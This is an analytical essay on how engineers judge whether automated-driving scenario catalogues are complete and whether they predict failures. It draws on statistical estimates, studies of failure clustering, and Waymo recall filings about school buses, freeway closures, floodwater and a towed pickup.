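A catalogue's editor has to decide whether a cut-in on a wet road is a separate scenario type, whereas a biologist can usually look to nature for the boundary between species. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) shows that such decisions add up quickly, because n independent yes/no features give 2ⁿ classes. Each extra feature therefore doubles the number of classes a log could be missing.

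To see the effect on the estimates, keep the same 50,000 segments and change only the catalogue. If an editor splits every type into wet and dry versions, some types seen twice become two types seen once, and some common types have just one wet example. If the editor merges types in pairs instead, many of the one-off types disappear into common ones. The counts might change like this:

| Catalogue | Seen once | Seen twice | Unseen share | Unseen types, at least | Fleet encounters a day |
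|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types merged in pairs | 4 | 2 | 0.00008 | 4 | 58 |
| Original types | 12 | 4 | 0.00024 | 18 | 173 |
| Each type split in two | 24 | 8 | 0.00048 | 36 | 346 |

These counts are invented, but Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, found a similar effect in highD. They trained a network to sort 9,841 motorway segments into 64, 128 or 253 types and ran the coupon-collector simulation on each version. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the simulation required 3,853 segments for 64 types, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. By this rule, the recordings are complete with 64 types but far from complete with 128.

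This result is compatible with Hauer's finding that the number of known types makes no difference, although Roßberg and colleagues say the two conflict. Hauer's motorway distributions had no very rare known types. Splitting types more finely creates some, and the simulation then needs more draws to include them. A type seen once in 9,841 segments would by itself require about 29,500 draws, close to the result for 128 types. These frequencies also differ from those of real traffic, because Roßberg's team balanced the data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common.

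Merging types until the estimate looks good would make it useless. If the only two types are "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", every method here gives an estimate of zero unseen types. Like coverage metrics, the estimates also leave out any detail the catalogue doesn't record, such as a towed trailer.

### Koopman's heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk on automated vehicle safety, Koopman (2018) asks what a billion miles of testing would achieve. Koopman imagines two cases in which the car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and engineers fix everything they find.

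| | 100 possible surprises | 100,000 possible surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Each one occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Seen during a billion test miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% of them |
| Seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| After the fixes, the car meets a surprise | Almost never | Every 1.01 million miles |

The third row isn't in Koopman's talk, but it follows from the same numbers and would let a developer tell the two cases apart. In either case, the cars meet about 1,000 surprises. If nearly all of these occur only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 99% of future surprises will also be new. A rule that tests for one undiscovered type at a time can't tell the cases apart, because both cars pass it after a billion miles, which rules out any surprise that happens more than once per 334 million miles.

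A stopping rule should therefore limit how often the fleet meets unseen types in total, however rare each one is, and allow for the harm they could cause. In the worked example, the fleet meets something unlisted 0.086 times an hour, and engineers could add this to the risk calculation as one more exposure. If one such encounter in 10,000 injured somebody, the fleet would cause an injury about every two months. But the one-in-10,000 rate is a guess, because engineers can't simulate a scenario that hasn't been described.

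In the case with 100,000 surprises, another billion miles would remove only about 1% more of them, so it may be sensible to stop mining even though the catalogue is very incomplete. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that cars have to be able to detect that they are facing a surprise and stay safe anyway. In a more recent essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that companies will never catch every edge case and should ask whether they have caught enough to accept the remaining risk. Koopman thinks robotaxis will depend on remote assistants for a long time, which works only if the car can detect when it needs help.

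It is not settled whether traffic has such a heavy tail, and Koopman puts a question mark after the phrase on his slide. The answer depends partly on the driving system. A ladder, a mattress and a sofa on the road are three new scenario types for software that has to recognise each object, but perhaps only one for software that avoids anything solid. A system that generalises well could make many rare types much less dangerous, even if nobody has recorded them.

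### Arguing that a catalogue is complete

Experts can also argue that a catalogue is complete by reasoning about what traffic consists of. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024) set out a formal way to do this in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*. They start with the claim that a catalogue's structure is complete for a particular use and divide it into smaller claims, such as "the catalogue defines every basic interaction between the ego vehicle and one other road user". For each claim, they state the opposite and look for evidence of it. If they find some, either the catalogue has a gap or the reasoning that links the claims is wrong.

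Completeness can be treated as a yes-or-no property of the structure, and coverage as a percentage that describes how well recorded values fill it. Evidence for a claim can come from knowledge or from data. For example, radar can't detect colour, so a catalogue for a radar-only system can omit colour and still be complete.

To test the claim about basic interactions, Glasmacher and colleagues applied their rules to inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four German urban junctions. They found 59,253 interactions, with at least one in every second of the recordings. Each rule has to describe an interaction positively. A category such as "non-vehicle" would absorb anything unfamiliar, so it is allowed only if somebody shows that the system needs no finer distinction.

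Unlike counting, this approach can identify a plausible scenario that nobody has recorded. It also requires experts to explain why they split types as they did, and the statistical estimates are hard to interpret without that explanation. But Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that argument alone can't identify unforeseen scenarios. Their example also assumes a system that responds only to how objects move. It leaves out perception, so it doesn't cover the low trailer in the evening sun.

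If the 59,253 interactions were independent, finding none outside the catalogue would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 20,000 interactions at the four junctions falls outside it. For urban junctions in general, the sample size is closer to four, and finding no new type at four junctions doesn't rule out, at the same confidence level, that half of all junctions have one. To bring that figure below 5%, the researchers would need to find no new type at 59 randomly chosen junctions.

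## Testing whether a catalogue predicts where a learned system fails

A catalogue can match every moment of a log without showing where a particular software release will fail, which developers would like to know before deciding what to test. Practitioners interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient.

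A more direct way to judge catalogues is to measure how well each predicts failures on driving that nobody has tested yet. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of this kind between an expert-built catalogue and a mined one on driving logs, though several experiments have covered parts of it.

### How the test would work

Any catalogue divides driving into cells. A cell might be "cut-in on a wet road" or group 17 from a clustering program. The test has five steps:

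1. Give each catalogue the same number of cells, and put every segment into exactly one of them.
2. Run the release on one set of logs in simulation, and estimate each cell's failure rate.
3. Rank the cells from worst to best, and mark the worst ones until they hold 10% of the driving.
4. Run the same release on fresh logs from other days and places, and calculate the score below.
5. Repeat step 4 with the next release.

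Score = new failures in the marked cells / all new failures

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* rejects the number of failures found as a measure of coverage because nobody knows how many failures there are in total. This score can be calculated without that total because it uses only the failures that appear in the fresh logs.

The control is a random division with the same number and sizes of cells as the catalogue. It should score about 10% on fresh logs but much higher on the logs used for the ranking. If 100 failures fall at random into 100 equal cells, the ten cells with the most failures will hold about 30 of them.

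Small cells can also distort a ranking by failure rate. A cell with one failure in 50 segments has a rate of 2%, so it ranks above a cell with 30 failures in 3,000, though the evidence of a high failure rate is much stronger for the second. Engineers can reduce this effect by adding to each cell's counts the same number of hypothetical segments that fail at the overall rate. If that rate is 0.1%, adding 1,000 segments and one failure to each cell changes the rates to 0.19% and 0.78%, which reverses the order.

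The software also has to assign each segment to a cell without using the simulation result. Otherwise someone could define a cell as "segments on which the release fails" and score 100% without predicting anything.

A mined catalogue can be built from traffic or from failures, and the two kinds should be tested separately. Traffic-based catalogues, such as Hauer and colleagues' motorway groups, define their categories without any information about the driving system, while failure-based catalogues define them around cases where some system went wrong. For expert-built and traffic-based catalogues, the release's failures affect only the ranking.

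### An invented example

Suppose the fresh logs produce 100 failures. Three catalogues have each marked the 10% of driving that they rank worst.

| Division | Failures in the marked 10% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 10 | 6 to 17 |
| Expert types | 20 | 13 to 29 |
| Cells mined from failures | 35 | 26 to 45 |

Comparing the last two intervals, which overlap slightly, understates the evidence for a difference because both catalogues were tested on the same 100 failures. A better test counts the failures that only one catalogue marked. Suppose both catalogues marked the same 12 failures, the expert catalogue alone marked 8 more, and the mined one alone marked 23 more. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 23 would happen about 1% of the time. The mined catalogue is therefore probably better, but its lead could be from about 4 to 26 percentage points.

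With only 20 failures, the same scores would mean that one catalogue marked 4 and the other marked 7. If both marked the same two failures, the comparison would depend on the 2 that only the first marked and the 5 that only the second marked. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

Repeated failures weaken the evidence too. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that counting failures without accounting for similar scenarios biases an evaluation. Suppose 15 of the mined catalogue's 23 extra failures happened at one junction, where the release kept missing the same half-hidden traffic light. Counting those 15 as one failure leaves a split of 8 to 9, so the mined catalogue has almost no lead. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for finding simulated failures, filters out near-copies by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds just before they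 collide. That would probably merge the 15, but it could also merge similar collisions that have different causes.

### When the software changes

Suppose that 25 of the 35 failures in the mined catalogue's marked cells came from the low-trailer fault, and that 6 of these were also in the expert catalogue's marked cells. If the developer fixes the fault and nothing else changes, the same amount of driving produces 75 failures. The mined catalogue's marked cells now hold 10 of them (13%) and the expert catalogue's hold 14 (19%). The expert catalogue now predicts more of the failures, though a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

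To tell which of two ways the mined catalogue may have gone wrong, engineers can keep its cells and rank them again using the new release's failures.

| Division | Old release | New release, old ranking | New release, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expert types | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Mined cells, borders still useful | 35% | 13% | 30% |
| Mined cells, borders out of date | 35% | 13% | 13% |

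In the third row, the cells still separate hard driving from easy driving, and only their order was wrong. In the fourth, the cell borders were based on a fault that no longer exists, so the developer has to mine the logs again. Ranking the cells again requires a new batch of failures, which engineers can get by running the new release on the original logs.

A release can also introduce new faults. Suppose retraining makes the software detect cyclists late, although the old release never failed around one. An expert-built catalogue probably already has a cyclist entry, so engineers will see the failure rate for that entry rise. A catalogue built only from the old release's failures may have put all cyclists into one large cell of unremarkable driving, where a few new failures hardly change the cell's average failure rate.

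### Predicting failures from an embedding

Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo trained a network to predict which logged segments would be difficult (*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, 2022). They drew two overhead pictures of each segment, one of the ego vehicle's path and one of the road and the other road users. One network learned to tell whether two pictures came from the same segment, which produced an embedding. A second network learned to predict, from the embedding alone, whether a planner under development would cause a collision or near miss in simulation. Its training data contained 5,600 segments where a planner did and 80,000 where none did, from several planners and regions.

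They tested the scores on a different planner, trained by imitation on data recorded more than six months after the predictor's. They sorted 20,000 randomly chosen segments into ten groups by predicted difficulty. The new planner collided, left the road and missed its route more often in the groups with higher scores. Some of what makes driving difficult for one planner therefore also makes it difficult for another.

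The scores were also useful in training. When training used a tenth of the data and gradually favoured difficult segments, the planner collided in 1.25% of test segments, compared with 1.46% when training used all the data.

It is less clear how much the predictor had learned beyond "there is traffic nearby". From a random sample, Bronstein and colleagues estimated that the ego vehicle was the only moving road user in half of the segments, and that in another quarter the other road users might be too far away to matter. If every collision happens in the remaining quarter, marking segments at random within that quarter until they make up 10% of all driving would catch 40% of the collisions. That beats the mined catalogue in the invented example, with one rule and no knowledge of the planner. A real test should include this rule as a second control. Bronstein and colleagues acknowledge that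 a simple rule for removing quiet driving might replace their model.

An engineer can use a difficulty score of 0.9 to choose a segment to look at, but can't tell from the score whether the trailer, the sun or the junction is the problem, so a difficulty score isn't a catalogue either.

*Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024) describes work at the robotaxi company Zoox that combined scenario groups with difficulty scores. The researchers trained a network on 14 million ten-second snippets to fill in hidden parts of the scene. They grouped scenarios by clustering the network's embeddings, so the groups came from traffic data. A small addition to the network gave each scenario a difficulty score. The researchers trained this addition on 80,000 snippets, half of which had ended in a simulated collision.

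They then re-simulated 800,000 other logged scenarios, about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. Because they knew which scenarios produced collisions, they could compare four ways of choosing a smaller set to simulate.

| How scenarios were chosen | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Nothing | A 10% sample finds about 130 collisions |
| Evenly across clusters | Traffic | Represents every group, including rare ones |
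| Clusters, with difficult ones favoured | Traffic and earlier failures | Represents every group and favours difficult ones |
| Most difficult first | Earlier failures | Finds the most collisions but skips 8% of the clusters |

The failure-trained score was the best predictor, as one would expect if training on the system's failures helps. But a developer who uses only this score to choose tests will never test some kinds of driving, and so will miss any new failures that a release introduces there. The score also gives no clear way to estimate the total number of collisions, whereas sampling from clusters does. If engineers simulate a sample of 500 from a cluster's 10,000 scenarios and see two collisions, they can estimate 40 for the whole cluster.

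Farid and colleagues note that training on past collisions ties the score to one simulator and one driving system. Some of the collisions were also false, partly because of the usual problems with replaying recorded traffic.

Neither experiment included expert types, but Zoox's data would be large enough for the full test. Half of the scenarios could set the rankings and the other half the new failures. With about 650 failures, a score of 20% would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points.

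### The same scenario type, different systems

A scenario type's failure rate can differ widely between systems, so one ranking of scenario types may not suit them all. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports results for two learned planners in 64 scenarios where the vehicle ahead brakes. Flow Planner failed in 42% of them and Diffusion Planner in 11%. With a different setting of one constant in the scenario generator, the rates were 13% and 8%. An expert-built catalogue could file all of these scenarios under "lead vehicle brakes", but an engineer who knew only the second pair of rates would badly underestimate how often Flow Planner can fail in them.

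Faults partly transfer from one planner to another. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated driver to crash into an automated vehicle on a motorway. It succeeded 28.6% of the time against the rule-based planner it had trained against, and 10% of the time against a learned planner it had not trained against. With naturalistic drivers, the crash rate was roughly one in a million.

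They also sorted the crashes into five types adapted from official US crash records. Both planners had crashes of the same four types, and the same type was most common for both, although one planner crashed nearly three times as often as the other. Types based on the vehicles' positions and angles seem to be of little help in identifying which planner was driving or why it failed.

Clustering the crashes had a related weakness. When the researchers limited the attacking driver to manoeuvres seen in real traffic, many of the crashes happened because both vehicles moved into the same lane at once. The clustering software marked some of these as outliers, apparently because the vehicles collided only after both had finished changing lanes. Groups made by clustering failures can therefore also reflect how a crash looks rather than what caused it.

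Mature software may fail too rarely to support any ranking. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of a commercial automated truck and added random errors to the position the truck perceived. The truck's planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, while a simple academic driving model collided in 40% of runs. At Zoox's rate of one collision in about 615 scenarios, collecting 100 failures takes about 62,000 simulations, and testing the next release takes as many again.

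Targeted search finds failures faster. One method, which learns the perception errors most likely to cause a collision, succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs, and clustering the failures it found gave three patterns. Another method caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but with much more plausible errors. Engineers can use these failures to diagnose the planner, and perhaps to set cell boundaries. But the failures are unsuitable as the "new failures" in the test, because targeted search doesn't produce them in the proportions found in real driving.

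### Grouping the failures themselves

Engineers who have already collected failures can cluster those instead of the traffic. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compared 99 ways of clustering the failures of networks that process images. The six cases included steering, drowsiness detection and spotting a child left in a car. The researchers introduced the causes of failure themselves, such as poor lighting or a badly set camera, so they knew which cause applied to each image.

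The best methods used a network trained on other images to describe each failing image, then compressed the description and looked for dense groups. On average, 94.3% of the images in a group shared a cause, and the groups covered 96.7% of the causes. The methods still worked when a cause accounted for fewer than one in ten failures. However, the researchers introduced these causes on purpose, which probably made them easier to separate than a fault involving a trailer, low sun and one detector. The study also tested networks on their own, not whole driving systems.

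Testing whether a catalogue predicts failures requires counting the successes in each group as well as the failures, because failures alone don't give a failure rate. Suppose 40 of 100 failures happened at night. If 40% of the driving was also at night, the system fails no more often in the dark than it does on average. If only 5% of the driving was at night, darkness is a serious weakness.

Slice discovery methods avoid this problem by searching successes and failures together for groups with a high error rate. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that forms groups from an embedding, the correct labels and the network's answers. The researchers tested it in 1,235 settings with known weaknesses, using ordinary photographs, medical images and brain recordings. They formed the groups on one set of examples and scored them on another, much as the predictive test requires.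 The method recovered only 36% of the known weak groups, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The researchers had defined all of the known groups in advance from existing labels.

Someone also has to interpret each group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs and describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then found enough photographs in a new sample to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

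| Photographs the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| A random selection of the detector's errors | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over the random selection was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the discovered groups (61%), so fitting most of the photographs did not make a description more likely to be correct. The three students who saw each group all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases.

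The likely reason is that these methods look for errors. A method may return 20 photographs in which the detector missed broccoli on pizza and leave out hundreds of similar ones in which it found the broccoli, which makes the misses look like a clear pattern. Someone mining a fleet log would make the same mistake by adding "low trailer" to a catalogue after seeing 20 missed trailers, without checking how many the detector had found.

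Descriptions written by language models still need to be checked. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses one model to explain each failure from video and another to group the explanations. A language model judged that 76% of the explanations agreed with an expert's on simulated kitchen robots, and 57% on real robots. The paper also groups dashcam videos of car crashes, but without a large set of expert labels to check those groups against. Videos of other cars' crashes also can't reveal the faults of a particular driving system.

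### Listed attributes against discovered groups

The closest published comparison between the two approaches uses photographs of celebrities. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested an image classifier on 202,599 photographs that people had already labelled with attributes such as "wearing hat" and "smiling". The classifier failed to label 5.6% of them as a person. The researchers searched pairs of attributes for the groups on which it failed most often, then compared these with groups found by Domino and other methods that don't use the attributes.

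The table compares one listed group with the top groups from Domino and Spotlight, another discovery method. The listed group's share of the misses can be calculated from its size and error rate.

| Group | Source | Share of photographs | Error rate | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a hat, not bald | Listed attributes | 4.8% | 44% | 38% |
| Domino's top group | Discovered | 5.8% | 62% | 64% |
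| Spotlight's top group | Discovered | 2.0% | 92% | 33% |

These results would clearly favour the discovered groups only if they came from fresh photographs. Domino uses the classifier's answers to form its groups, so it can collect errors without finding anything they have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues read the 64% as a warning, since one concept is unlikely to explain so many misses. They also struggled to identify what the photographs in the discovered groups shared. We can't tell from the comparison whether Domino found a real weakness that is hard to put into words or only collected errors.

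The two approaches at least found different groups of photographs. For each discovered group, the researchers divided the number of photographs it shared with a listed group by the number in either group. The result was never above 0.32, and identical groups would score 1.

Their own method, which has software label the attributes, also found weaknesses in pedestrian detectors. For one detector, the worst of the top five groups held 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, against an average of 5.7%, so it would account for roughly half of all the misses. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour kept appearing for this detector and a second one, and people had put all three on the list of attributes. The estimate corrects for labelling mistakes and can be too high. The search also chose and measured the worst groups on the same images, so some of the difference may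 be luck.

### The case for each side

Experts can write an entry before anything has failed. They know that low sun blinds cameras and that objects fall off vans, and they can explain why either might cause a crash. This knowledge adds little to a catalogue's score on the predictive test. If one of the 100 new failures involves a falling ladder, predicting it adds one percentage point, the same as predicting a scraped wing mirror. Weighting failures by the injuries they would probably cause would help, but a ladder that appears in neither set of logs would still add nothing to the score. A low score is therefore a good reason not to use an expert-built catalogue to allocate most of the simulation budget, but it does little to justify deleting the catalogue's rare entries.

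Proponents of mining reply that the list of plausible causes is very long, especially once combinations are included, and that reasoning alone doesn't rank them. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposed measure of how thoroughly simulated tests cover a set of listed categories, counts pairs of categories because failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. Ten fields with five values each give 1,125 pairs and 15,000 combinations of three. An expert can list all of these, but 100 failures are far too few to estimate a failure rate for each. No combination will include the towed trailer if nobody has made it a field. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find weaknesses only along the dimensions on its list.

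The strongest advantage of mining groups from logs is that it can reveal a combination that nobody listed. But a group may mean nothing to the engineer who has to fix its failures, so somebody has to describe it in words and check the description on new examples, as Johnson and colleagues did. A group may also have formed around the errors it is supposed to predict, which can be checked on fresh logs. Finally, it may disappear with the next release, which can be checked by repeating the test on that release.

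Some researchers already combine expert knowledge with automated clustering. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) clusters crash reports using 14 scenario templates and an embedding of each written account. Adding the embeddings separated crashes that shared a template but happened in different circumstances. In *CorrectAD* (2025), experts describe the causes of a sample of an end-to-end driving model's failures. A language model then extracts keywords from these descriptions, and a clustering program groups them into classes of causes.

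A developer could use the predictive test to judge such combinations one field at a time. Suppose an engineer studies a group of failures and proposes the field "towed object". The team adds it to the expert-built catalogue, ranks the cells again, and scores the old and new versions on fresh logs. Adding a field also increases the number of cells, so the control is a third version with a meaningless field that divides the driving in the same proportions, such as whether the segment's serial number is odd. If the version with "towed object" scores better than the control on this release and the next, the field belongs in the catalogue, regardless of whether it came from an expert or a clustering program.

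## What robotaxi recalls show about missing scenarios

Outsiders can't run the predictive test on a robotaxi company's software, but recall filings are a rough check on the same question. When a US manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must send NHTSA a report on the defect and how it was discovered. A robotaxi operator usually owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

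Most of the filings here come from Waymo, though the company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### School buses after a software release

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. The bus also extends a stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. A catalogue built from traffic rules would include this situation, but mining public recordings might miss it, since the 850 Argoverse 2 logs that Ramdhan and colleagues searched contained no stopped school bus with its stop arm out.

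In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its school-bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

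Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events. Waymo installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault but no collisions.

This looks like a lapsed pass, because the obstruction feature had existed before August without causing this behaviour. But the term doesn't fit perfectly, since Waymo doesn't say whether it had tested the earlier release around school buses, and a "rise" in such events implies that its cars had sometimes driven past them before.

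Rerunning an old test would have exposed the fault only if the test continued until the bus folded its arm away. Both releases would pass a test that ends once the car has stopped. Engineers would also have to vary where the car waits, because the fault appears only when the software calculates that the car is blocking someone.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car on a side street stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students who were getting off, and continued past its whole left side. This account and Waymo's filing both give the date 22 September, but their details differ, so they may describe different events.

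### One violation with two causes

According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin school district listed at least five more violations after Waymo told it that a software fix was in place.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus facing the other way. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The bus had several external cameras, including stop-arm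 cameras that photograph vehicles failing to stop.

The software had stopped in the right place and sent the assistant the right question, so the scenario type was hardly missing. A developer that uses help requests as triggers would have kept the clip, but the assistant's answer would have labelled it harmless. Someone would then have had to compare the answer with the video to find the mistake.

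This gap most resembles a missing detail in an existing entry. An ordinary school-bus entry describes the bus, the road and the light, and a simulation might supply the correct answer whenever the car requests one. Engineers could add a field for the answer, with values such as right, wrong and late, and require the car to stay put if the answer contradicts what its cameras show.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had worked (Reuters, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Schools in Austin had documented 19 school bus violations, and schools in Atlanta another six.

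Those totals don't show whether the November 2025 software worked, because they don't separate violations by cause. The software change may have worked as intended while wrong answers from assistants, or some third fault, caused new violations. An engineer using a traffic-based catalogue would file all of these under one entry and conclude that the remedy had failed, when sorting them by cause might show that one fault was fixed and another remained.

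Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of citations per school bus encountered would be better evidence.

### Closed freeway lanes, before and after a remedy

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

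These reasons call for different tests. If the software didn't recognise the zone, engineers need to test it on more layouts of signs and cones. If it recognised the zone but entered anyway, they need tests where it must choose between two dangers, such as a closed lane on one side and a vehicle stopped ahead. The software could pass a separate test for each danger and still have the fault.

Construction was a named category in WOD-E2E, the dataset of rare driving situations that Waymo researchers published in 2025, so the company had listed construction as a type before any of these events. The missing scenario was probably a combination of conditions.

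The 13 entries happened on three dates. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake when they reach the same closure, so the fleet may have encountered as few as three new situations. An engineer who treated the entries as 13 independent events would overestimate how varied the problem was.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after both groups of events. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The update helped the car recognize construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

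Rivers reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three probably involved the cars that entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The California DMV cited that incident when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV said the incident had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

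A new recall followed on 19 November because, Waymo says, a car may in unusual circumstances enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo is still working on a remedy and reports no collisions or injuries from these events (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The counts alone don't show whether the June software reduced the problem, because the distance driven on freeways in each period is not given.

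Whether this was the same failure again also depends on how an editor defines the scenario types. If "construction zone" and "closed lane" are one type, the June remedy didn't last. If they are separate, the autumn incidents may include layouts that the June tests didn't cover.

The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they formed a blockade on Interstate 280. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan explains that a patrol car with its lights on zigzags slowly across all the lanes to prevent overtaking and open a gap in the traffic ahead. Hogan treats this as a novel situation with no clear rule. Many drivers don't know the manoeuvre, but California's driver handbook describes it as a "traffic break" and includes the instruction to slow to the officer's speed. An expert working from the handbook could have added it to a scenario catalogue, while a clustering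 program might have detected only a slow vehicle changing lanes.

### Floodwater and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed and drove on. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as slowing without stopping on faster roads.

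WOD-E2E files flooded roads under "Foreign Object Debris". Slowing down and continuing is often a reasonable response to debris but can be a bad one to deep water, so a good average test result for the category could hide this failure. Water depth and speed limit are the obvious fields to add.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied the final remedy, and it required an amended report. A restriction like this can protect passengers the same day, but it also makes the catalogue look more complete. Flooded roads now fall outside the operational design domain, so coverage of that domain rises even though the software handles water no better. Flooded roads should stay in the catalogue because cars can still encounter them when a forecast is wrong or a water main bursts on a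 dry day.

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where people direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The car was in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Any set of traffic rules includes police hand signals, but an expert-built catalogue probably omits how long the officer stays visible after giving one. If the software responds only to what it currently detects, the car can stop obeying an instruction to wait when a passing van hides the officer.

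In the cases of the flooded road, the officer and the school buses, the car first did something sensible, then failed a few seconds later. A test that scores only the first response would miss all of these failures. For scenarios like these, it is safer to continue the test run until the reason for stopping has gone.

### A pickup towed backwards

The best candidate for a scenario type that nobody had listed comes from Waymo's first recall, in February 2024. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stretched across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup.

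Waymo said its software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck were persistently facing different ways. A vehicle normally travels roughly where its front is pointing, or straight back when it reverses, but the pickup did neither.

An engineer could have listed even this scenario in advance. Tow trucks are common, and the engineer could have created a field for the angle between the direction a vehicle faces and the direction it moves. That field would also cover a car skidding on ice. But engineers had little reason to think of it before the crash, and a list of manoeuvres such as cut-ins and lane changes doesn't suggest it.

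Mining has an advantage in a case like this. The pickup would have moved differently from the forecast at every moment, so a trigger based on prediction error could have saved the clip even if no one had thought of towed vehicles. This advantage depends on the fleet having met a similar pickup earlier and passed it safely. The second collision came within minutes of the first, too soon for engineers to turn the first into a test.

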